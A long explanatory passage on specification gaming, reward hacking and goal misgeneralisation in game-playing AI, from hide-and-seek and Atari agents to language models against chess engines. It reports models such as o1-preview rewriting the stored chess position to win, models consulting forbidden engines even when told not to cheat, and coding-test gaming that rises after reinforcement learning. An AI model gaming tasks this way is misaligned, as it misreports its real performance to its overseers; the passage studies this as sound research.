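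Hide-and-seek is harder to judge because it has no printed rules, only the general idea that the simulated world should behave like the real one. Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six stages of strategy they present as evidence of growing skill, but near the end of the paper they also list it among the ways players exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected box surfing but found it exciting. The seekers had combined a ramp, a box and a locked position into a multi-step plan, which is impressive whether or not the physics is right. But the plan wouldn't help seekers catch hiders in a real building.

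The hiders also removed ramps from the seekers' reach in two ways. They dragged a ramp to the edge and locked it, which would work in a real playground with good locks, or pushed it through a solid wall, which would be impossible there. Both methods earned the same reward, so training did not favor the legitimate one, and a developer who looked only at the hiders' reward couldn't have told which one they were using.

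### Whether developers can patch each fault

Developers can sometimes fix the bugs in a game program and train again until only good play is left. Lehman and colleagues describe one case from NERO, a video game in which players train robots. The robots learned to wiggle up walls, but after the developers closed that loophole, the robots walked around walls as intended. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam and jumped by exploiting errors in his physics code. After he fixed the errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physical laws.

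Other repairs were followed by new exploits. Physicists asked a group working on evolutionary search to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The search put all the atoms in the same place, which the physicists' energy model allowed. After the physicists patched the model, the search found more solutions with very low energy, but these broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

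The hide-and-seek case looks more like the carbon atoms than like NERO. Walls and a penalty stopped the agents from running endlessly, but under the same reward they then learned to surf and to make ramps vanish. According to Dharna and colleagues, the next exploit even used part of the repair, because the hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through a wall at the corner of the field.

A variant of the game shows that a penalty can change how agents carry out a behaviour without stopping it. Baker and colleagues scattered food in the middle of the field and rewarded the seekers for collecting it and the hiders for preventing that. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead the hiders pushed the seekers, who couldn't move during the preparation phase, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers hadn't intended this, though it involved no physics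 bug. In the standard version, hiders received a small penalty for going too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers applied the penalty for the whole game, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers into the corner from a distance with a long box, though this took about twice as much training.

The order in which programs found the two StarCraft exploits is less certain than it looks. Dharna and colleagues write that the programs found the hand-over after the developers had closed the loophole of the recovering shields. But Foerster places the hand-over in the first experiments, and the benchmark's published reward still gives points for damaging shields that have recovered. The exploits also depend on different rewards. Letting shields recover helps only when damage earns points, while leaving the battle works when the reward is a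 plain +1 for winning. Switching from points to victory should have fixed the problem, but it removed only the incentive to let shields recover and left the other exploit available.

Training favors the strategy that earns the most reward among those the learning program can find. Suppose good play in some game wins 70 percent of the time, exploiting a known fault wins 95 percent, and exploiting a fault nobody has noticed wins 85 percent. After the known fault is fixed, the win rate falls to 85 percent, and the developer may well be satisfied, not knowing what good play would achieve. Good play becomes the best option only when every fault that wins more often is gone or is too hard for the learning program to find.

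Learning programs can find more faults as they improve. In hide-and-seek, a developer who stopped training after 110 million games would have seen shelters and ramps but no surfing. Earlier programs on the Oracle task never discovered the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly. A game program in which no learner has yet found a fault may therefore still contain faults that a stronger learner would find.

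The repairs also depended on somebody watching. Foerster's team mistook rising rewards for progress until they looked at the battles, where they could easily see units walking off the field instead of fighting. A fault that produced ordinary-looking battles would have been much harder to spot. All these programs kept to the moves they had been given, unlike the language models that have won at chess by altering the stored position.

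## When the player can alter the game from outside

AlphaZero can only choose among legal moves. A language model produces text, and developers can connect it to a computer that runs some of this text as commands and returns the results as text. If a chess game is running on that computer, the model can use commands to enter its moves, but it may also be able to change the game's files.

On a computer, a chess game consists of a stored position and a program that updates it. The program checks that each move is legal, stores the new position and tests whether the game is over. If s is the stored position, a the move and f the rules for moving the pieces, the next position is

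s′ = f(s, a)

A player with access to the file can bypass the transition function f and set the next state s′ to any position, including a won one. That position correctly counts as a win, since the win condition is as exact as before. But a won position is evidence of good play only if legal moves were the only way to reach it.

### Seven models against Stockfish

In February 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human and, according to TIME, than any of the models in the study. Fortune (2025) reports that the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Before each move, the models could also write notes that the researchers could read.

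Two of the seven models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, tried to interfere with the game without any hint from the researchers. The other five were o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and QwQ-32B-Preview from Alibaba. TIME reports that o1-preview tried in 37 percent of its games and R1 in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of its games, or about one attempt in six. A table of wins alone would have made o1-preview look like the best chess player of the seven.

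Press reports differ on the number of games. TIME describes hundreds of trials with each model, while other coverage gives 45 attempts in 122 games for o1-preview and 11 in 74 for R1. Those counts work out to 37 percent for o1-preview, which matches TIME's figure, and 15 percent for R1, where TIME gives 11 percent.

In one game that TIME describes, o1-preview was losing to Stockfish. It wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then changed the stored position so that it was far ahead, and Stockfish resigned. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, reports that the engine resigned when its evaluation put it the equivalent of five pawns behind, so a model could win without delivering checkmate.

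Fortune also counts a model's use of Stockfish to find its next move as cheating. This leaves the stored position unchanged, and every move it produces is legal. A developer who replayed the game from the opening would notice a rewritten position, because no legal move leads to it, but would find nothing wrong with moves taken from Stockfish.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never interfered with the game at first. Chess.com reports that they interfered in more than two-thirds of games when the researchers described Stockfish to them as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". The Decoder reports that these models tried interfering only after the researchers specifically suggested it, which would be a much stronger hint than describing the opponent.

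Ladish told TIME that the figures are approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. o1-preview interfered more often in preliminary trials, but the rate later dropped, and the researchers left those trials out of the final results. Volkov, who led the study, suspects that OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards. He also thinks the study underestimates R1's success rate, because DeepSeek's service was overloaded at the time and R1 had less time to think than o1-preview.

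### A lost game of tic-tac-toe

*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) gave o1, o3-mini and R1 a similar choice in tic-tac-toe, but only in writing. Each model read a description of a computer with a half-finished game on it, including the game's code and the commands for making a move, reading or editing a file, running the game or leaving. The model then answered with the action it would take. The computer did not exist, so the results show what the models proposed, not what they could have carried out.

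The model played X and had the next move. The top row was O, X, O, the middle row was X, O, X, and the bottom row was empty. O could complete a diagonal in either bottom corner, and X could block only one of them. X couldn't win on this move either, so every legal move lost if O then completed an open diagonal.

Malmqvist varied the instruction that came before the description. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model chose to edit a file, usually the one containing the board.

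| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The aim is to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Never consider a move that leads to losing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Will do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| An "evil" player that aims to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Always finds a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |

The models almost never interfered with the game when told only to win, even though the game was lost. They made a losing move instead. When told never to consider a losing move, they left the game in 51 to 66 percent of answers, which is a sensible way to comply when every move loses. They never left under any other instruction.

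Malmqvist emphasises that o3-mini edited files in 37.1 percent of its answers overall and o1 in 17.5 percent. He concludes that better reasoning makes models more likely to exploit loopholes. But these averages depend on how many of the six instructions push the model towards interference, and three models are too few to show a trend. In the chess study, o3-mini didn't interfere without a hint. Malmqvist doesn't state how many answers he collected for each instruction. He also gives the rate for the "creative" instruction as 77.3 percent, while his figures for the three models average 74.7 percent.

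### How much the setting contributed

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to the word "cheating". López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, quotes him as saying it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available, which here included rewriting the board. López adds that the researchers hadn't told the models to keep to legal moves. If they had, and the models had still broken the rules, he would call it a real alignment problem.

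This is a good objection to the word "cheating", which suggests a guilty mind, but specification gaming doesn't require one, as the CoastRunners boat shows. Someone who asks for a win at chess normally wants the win to come from playing chess. In at least one game, o1-preview's notes also contained a distinction between winning and winning fairly, so it hadn't simply mistaken file editing for part of the game.

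López quotes the researchers as concluding that models like o1-preview and R1 "will often hack the benchmark by default" and that reasoning models "may resort to hacking to solve difficult problems". The second claim is cautious, and the results support it. The first is harder to defend because the default instruction, to win against a "powerful" chess engine, wasn't neutral. According to The Decoder, the researchers themselves thought that mentioning the opponent's power was enough to set off o1-preview's interference.

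Both studies also left the model no fair way to win, so they measure how often a model interferes when it would otherwise lose. That may be very different from how often it interferes when it could win by playing well. Dharna and colleagues mostly exclude highly staged demonstrations from their collection of surprising behaviour, because they want cases that turned up while researchers were studying something else. Ladish told TIME that the behaviour is "cute now" but will be much less so in systems as smart as people in strategically important areas. He may well be right, but a chess game against Stockfish can't test that prediction.

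### Newer models and a chess engine within reach

No published study seems to have repeated the Palisade experiment on models from 2026 and counted changes to the stored position. The closest is a set of chess and Go games in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests for cheating. The games tested whether a model would consult a game engine, the milder of the two behaviours in the Palisade study. Each model had to win from a favourable position against another language model, so it had a chance of winning by its own play. A settings file on the computer showed how to reach an engine. Finding this information didn't count as cheating, but sending a request to the engine did.

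Grok 4.7 did so in 100 percent of games, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93 percent, GPT-6 Sol in 82 percent, Muse Spark 1.3 in 50 percent, Kimi K3 in 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 25 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 2 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. So this kind of behaviour does not require an unbeatable opponent. The rates also depend on the software that connects each model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced each company's own software with a general-purpose version, the rate rose from 25 to 57.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra but fell from 31 to 14 percent for Kimi K3.

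Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine, in which the model plays Stockfish without being told so and has access to another engine. The original instruction said that the researchers wanted to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. With this wording, Astra used the other engine in 90 percent of games and Fable in 30 percent. When the instruction instead said that they wanted to measure the model's "chess ability with other players", the rates fell to 15 percent and zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop was large, from 18 games to 3.

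Phan and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the original sentence sets an impossible task and leaves the model unsure what the researchers expect. But Stockfish was still the opponent after the wording changed, so the game was just as hard to win. The new sentence also suggests a contest between players, in which outside help is more obviously out of place, so the experiment can't show which part of the wording caused the drop.

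Other tests come close to the one López wanted. Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. In chess, Astra and Fable then never consulted the engine, but Muse Spark still did in 27 percent of games and Gemini in 73 percent. When the added sentence was "Don't cheat!" instead, Astra and Fable again never consulted it, while Muse Spark did in 20 percent of games and Gemini in 87 percent. An unclear task can't easily explain Gemini's behaviour.

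A staged test might also mislead because the model recognises it as a test and treats it as a puzzle, or behaves unusually well. Across all their tasks, Phan and colleagues found cheating in 74.6 percent of the runs in which a model said it suspected a test of its honesty, and in 62.3 percent of the others. Suspicion didn't go with better behaviour, but the comparison can't show whether it made behaviour worse, because some models and tasks may produce more of both suspicion and cheating.

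### An instruction in place of a reward

The boat, the StarCraft units and the hide-and-seek players learned their tricks because the tricks earned reward over many games. The language models playing chess had fixed parameters, so winning one game did not make them more likely to behave the same way in the next. They were responding to an instruction, which is why rewording one sentence could take Astra from 90 percent to 15. Nothing similar would work on the boat, because it had no instructions. The chess game also gave the models no reward, so a developer can judge their behaviour only against the instruction and what its author evidently meant.

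Training on other tasks could still have made the behaviour more likely. Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Ladish suspects that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". The chess study can't settle this, because although the two models that interfered without a hint had been trained this way and GPT-4o hadn't, o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models and did not interfere.

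A better test is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this for four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, a developer made the second model by training the first, partly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

None of their eight settings is a game. In two, the model writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer. The model games the specification if its program passes them all. In another, the model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The checker only checks that there is an answer in the right format, so a model can pass by making one up. In a sales setting, the model is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach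 it by recording an invalid sale.

The later model gamed its specifications more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56 percent, from DeepSeek's V3 to R1.

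The average increase was 301 percent in the three coding settings, to about four times the original rate, but only 43 percent in the other five. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because much of the training was coding. The models may have picked up similar tricks there, or harmless practice at solving problems may have carried over into gaming. The researchers couldn't inspect the training of the leading commercial models to find out which.

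Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination. The earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, and a model has to be able to operate the computer before it can game the task. Phan and colleagues separated ability from inclination to some extent by comparing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models on four tasks, none of them a board game. The older models found fewer of the planted opportunities and exploited a smaller share of those they found. However, newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning.

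Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six gamed their specifications more often at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed theirs at least as often with no written reasoning.

Research on games still lacks a direct comparison of the same model before and after reinforcement learning, playing both times on a computer where it can change the position. Palisade tested R1 at chess but not V3, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1.

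## When a high score comes from memorised or narrow play

A program can score highly without learning much about how to play, even when the reward is sensible, the software is sound and the program has no way to tamper with the game. Training strengthens whatever works in the situations that come up. If those situations never vary, a fixed list of moves may be enough to get a high score.

### Atari games without chance

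Researchers have long tested learning programs on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, using a collection called the Arcade Learning Environment. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain that the console had no source of randomness. Almost every game began in the same state, and the same joystick inputs always led to the same result. A program could therefore find one good sequence of moves and repeat it without looking at the screen.

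A method called the Brute was tested to show how far memorised play could go. It stores each game it has played as a branch of a tree, along with the points that branch earned. In each new game it replays the best branch so far, with an occasional random move in case another branch earns more. Because nothing in the game varies, trying a branch once is enough to establish its exact score.

After 50 million frames of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, the first neural-network program to reach human level in a large share of Atari games. In Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432 against DQN's 673. It did worse than DQN in the other three games, and in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2. But an earlier test with a different procedure had put the Brute ahead of the best learning method of the time in 45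 of 55 games. The Brute earned its points in working games, and the benchmark had no way to separate them from points earned by skill.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, there is a 0.25 probability that the environment repeats the program's previous move instead of carrying out its new one. If a memorised sequence changes direction 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Unlike a program that replays a fixed list of moves, one that responds to the screen can correct for a late move.

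With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's average changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Some researchers had already tried starting each game with a random number of idle moves, but everything after the start was still predictable. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under that rule. Replacing some moves with random ones would stop the Brute, but it can also push a careful player off the edge in Q*bert. With sticky actions, the player can usually cancel a dangerous move before it goes too far.

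### The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

With sticky actions, a program can't succeed by replaying memorised moves, but it may still respond to the wrong part of the screen. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the game controls the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained programs whose decisions people can read as a series of simple comparisons. Their Pong program mostly compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

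An agent can use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable indicator of the ball's position.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Their own program and ordinary neural networks both fell to the level of random play. This alone doesn't prove that the networks had been following the opponent's paddle, because they may have failed simply because the screen was unfamiliar. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, until the learner has hit it back. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human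 Intelligence*, tried this on agents from six training methods. Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily.

Researchers often check a network by mapping which parts of the screen affect its decisions. For Pong, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. They showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not how the network used it.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their readable program by removing the opponent from its input. It then learned to play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. The repair was easy because they already knew what was wrong. They describe the problem as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the oldest video games and a standard test for learning programs.

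### Easier games, lower scores

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers change a game by overwriting parts of its memory while it runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced 50 such changes to 16 games, and the collection later grew to more than 224. Many of them should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so when a program fails after one of these changes, a harder task doesn't explain the failure.

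Blüml and colleagues took most of their trained agents from other researchers and trained the rest themselves. All the agents had been trained only on the original games, and the team tested them on the altered ones with sticky actions and no further training. The table gives average scores for two of the six methods, PPO and IMPALA, excluding the best and worst quarters of the games.

| Game | Change | PPO before | PPO after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
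|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

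In Freeway, DQN scored 27 when the cars moved and 0 when they all stood still. IMPALA handled the changes best overall, but it too lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested with human players. They suggest several reasons for IMPALA's advantage but don't test them.

About 130 people took part in that comparison, and each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. Blüml and colleagues suspect that players were tired or had learned a safe route through the first maze.

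People and programs didn't face quite the same test, however. The people could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' parameters were fixed. The people also started from lower scores in some games. In the smaller study by Delfosse and colleagues, which had at least three people per game, human players lost the original Pong by an average of 13.7 points and the altered version by 12.2. A PPO agent went from winning by 16.0 to losing by 12.6. That large drop left the agent at about the level at which those people had played both versions.

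The zeros in Kangaroo also need a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points over a game, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. When the monkeys are removed, these agents lose their source of points. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on the version without dangers, and those agents scored 0 too, because they never found the reward for climbing. The zeros therefore reflect the same problem as CoastRunners, combined with sparse reward, and are weak evidence about how well an agent's skill carries over to new situations. Pong is much better evidence, since its points come from winning rallies and agents trained by the same method against the altered opponent won by 18.1 points.

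### The coin at the end of the level

The Pong agents were still trying to return the ball, but they relied on the wrong cue. A program can also learn to head for the wrong place. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether programs can handle levels they have never seen. A computer generates as many different levels as the researchers want. In each one, the character starts on the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach the only source of reward, a coin on the far right.

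In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agents received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and they learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

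Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, an agent still acts capably but receives little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal, one that had earned full reward in training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralisation is a robustness failure in which the agent keeps most of its skill. It differs from specification gaming because the agent that runs past the coin gets no reward for doing so.

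The success rate alone would be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The coin often lies in the character's path anyway. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, and it too ran past coins it could have collected.

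"Reach the end" is also just a guess at what the agents had learned. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached this wall, it kept moving right, so it hadn't been heading for the wall itself. The agent also had a value network, which guided training but didn't choose moves. Its values were highest just before the wall, and a coin on the screen made no noticeable difference. The value network and the network that chose moves had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

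An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although they needed only half the keys.

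### Two policies with the same reward

A small calculation shows why exact feedback can't prevent this. Suppose policy C goes to the coin and policy E goes to the right-hand end of the level. Both avoid every obstacle, and they take the same route whenever the coin is at the end. On every training level, each earns 10:

J(C) − J(E) = 10 − 10 = 0

After 100,000 levels, each policy has earned a million points. Their scores would still be equal after another million levels of the same kind, and the reward can't be made more accurate because it is already exact. The rewards contain no information about which policy the developer wants.

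Which of the two the program learns then depends on the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the easier one, for example the one that relies on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress. Moving right is a simple rule that applies nearly everywhere in CoinRun, while policy C also requires recognising a coin and steering towards it.

Now suppose the developer puts the coin in a random place in a fraction ε of the training levels. Policy C still earns 10 on each of them. Policy E earns 10 only if it happens to hit the coin on its way, which has probability h. The difference becomes

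J(C) − J(E) = 10ε(1 − h)

If ε is 0.02 and h is one half, policy C earns an extra 0.1 points per level, an advantage of about 1 percent. This advantage is small but always favours policy C, and over 100,000 levels policy E misses about 1,000 coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. They compared the agents on the same test levels, where the coin was always placed at random.

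### How much variety is enough

An agent can learn to seek the coin without seeing it everywhere in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. But Langosco and colleagues found a harder case in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. They trained agents with the cheese somewhere in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. So a developer can't assume that a little variety in training will fix every game because it fixed CoinRun.

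The kind of variety matters more than the number of levels. CoinRun's designers generated levels so that programs couldn't memorise them, and agents did get through levels they had never seen. But only the layouts and obstacles varied. The coin was always at the end, and adding more layouts of this kind would not have changed that. Someone has to notice which two things always occur together. In CoinRun this is obvious once the coin moves, but in Pong researchers needed a program with readable decisions to find the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle.

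Retraining an agent on an altered game helps it play that version. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents scored 456 in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze after training on the original maze, but 2,228 after training on the new one. Each retrained agent was tested on the same change it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a different one. A program's training opponents can be as narrow a sample as its mazes.

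### General-purpose models in unfamiliar games

Another approach is to train one model on a very wide range of material and then test it on games it doesn't know. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind, with abstract turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and then reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

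According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score depends heavily on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter set-up, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

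Only the first figure allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard set-up. On that set-up Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already reported in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores.

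In the Provider Adapter set-up, Astra also needed few attempts to work out the rules. ARC Prize compared the number of moves it made on each level with the median for people who completed that level. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. A method like the Brute, which must try many sequences to find a good one, would do badly on this measure. Astra also kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next, so it was working from something like a description of the game.

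These results make it hard to argue that programs trained with exact feedback can only play the games they practised. But they aren't a controlled test of broader training, because Astra differs from the Atari agents in size, design and training material, and ARC Prize doesn't measure the effect of each separately. ARC Prize also publishes some of its games, so companies can prepare for the format even if they haven't seen the games in the test.

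Astra can also adapt during a game in a way that the Atari agents couldn't. A typical Atari network chooses each move from the last four frames, so if its opponent in Pong starts to play differently, it has no record of earlier rallies that would show the change. Astra can try something, write down what happened and change its plan. The 37-percentage-point difference between the two set-ups suggests how much it relies on keeping its earlier reasoning.

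ARC Prize describes the games as tightly limited, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Some of the games contain guards and moving patrols, but these follow the rules of the game. They don't study Astra's play for positions it handles badly, which a prepared opponent can do in Go.

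## Why playing against itself leaves a program with gaps

In self-play, a program's opponent improves at the same pace but has the same habits. If neither copy tries a certain plan, neither learns to answer it, and a new opponent who tries it may win easily. Game theorists measure how much a player can lose this way.

### Exploitability

Go and chess, with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1, are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(σ, π) be the average result for a player using policy σ against an opponent using policy π. The value of the game, v, is the highest average result a player can guarantee against any opponent, which is also the average result when both sides play perfectly. If the players switch sides after each game, v is 0.

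A best response to π is a policy that does as well against π as any policy can. The exploitability of π is how much a best response gains above the value of the game:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

where the maximum is over all policies σ.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of

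½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25

Constant paper is the best response to this player, averaging 0.25, while constant rock would average 0 and constant scissors −0.25. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Only a player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

A best response can be a much worse player than the one it beats. Always playing paper, for example, loses to scissors every time, so its exploitability is 1.

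Wang and colleagues note that researchers can compute exploitability exactly in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers can still set a lower bound by finding an opponent that beats the program. If the opponent wins 80 of 100 games and loses 20, the program's exploitability is at least 0.6.

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has a perfect policy that needs no randomness, because the players move in turn and see the whole board. No program has found it, so every program has weak spots. Exploitability in the strict sense doesn't separate good programs from bad ones. Suppose a program always makes the same move in the same position, and there are no draws. An opponent that can beat it once from the side that should lose can repeat that game every time, and can win from the other side by playing perfectly. The program's exploitability is then 1, the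 maximum, whether it plays like a beginner or a champion. The difficulty of finding an opponent that wins is what matters in practice.

### Answering the latest version

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock and repeatedly trains a best response to its latest version. It learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and the cycle repeats. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a developer who compared only neighbouring versions would see excellent progress, even though exploitability stays at 1 throughout.

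One remedy is to train against all past versions. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, the learner finds the best response to the average of everything it has played so far, adds that response to the average and repeats. Suppose it starts with rock and changes its move whenever another is equally good. It then plays paper twice, followed by scissors, rock and paper three times each, and keeps repeating that cycle of three moves.

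| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0.01 |

The learner's average play settles at a third for each move, which nobody can exploit, but its latest move keeps changing. In round 100 it still plays a single move that an opponent could beat every time. The guarantee against exploitation therefore applies only to a player who chooses at random from the whole history of moves.

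Mathematicians have proved that this averaging works in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of policies. Go is such a game, but training a large neural network doesn't meet the proof's other conditions. The proof assumes an exact best response in every round, but a network trained on a limited number of games can only approximate one. It also assumes that the average includes every past version and that the finished player uses that average. Developers usually train a network mostly against its recent versions and release the latest one.

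The proof also assumes that the choice in each situation is independent of the others, but a network uses the same parameters everywhere, so training on one kind of position may worsen its play in another. The guarantee holds only in the long run, which may be far longer than any developer can keep training.

### What a rating leaves out

Developers usually track a program's progress with a rating, a single number based on its results. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used a rating system called TrueSkill to compare their program with a fixed pool of other agents. A rating lead of about 8.3 points meant winning roughly 80 percent of games.

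A single rating per player can't represent a cycle in which each player beats one opponent and loses to another. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, and they play one another equally often, they all end up with the same rating. Equal ratings imply that every match is even, but in each pair the same player always wins.

A rating is an average, so it also depends on which opponents the program plays. A program that beats 999 opponents and always loses to the thousandth will have an excellent rating until it has to play the thousandth often.

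### Whether cycles disappear among strong players

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue that cycles matter less as players improve. They picture all the policies in a game as a spinning top, with the strongest at the tip of the handle and the weakest at the point on the floor. The shape is wide where many policies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. It is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everyone.

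Czarnecki and colleagues start from the games that people enjoy. Players want to feel that they are improving, so a stronger player should usually beat a weaker one. They also want a choice of styles, and styles often counter one another. The researchers suggest that this variety fades near the highest level of play, where results depend mostly on skill.

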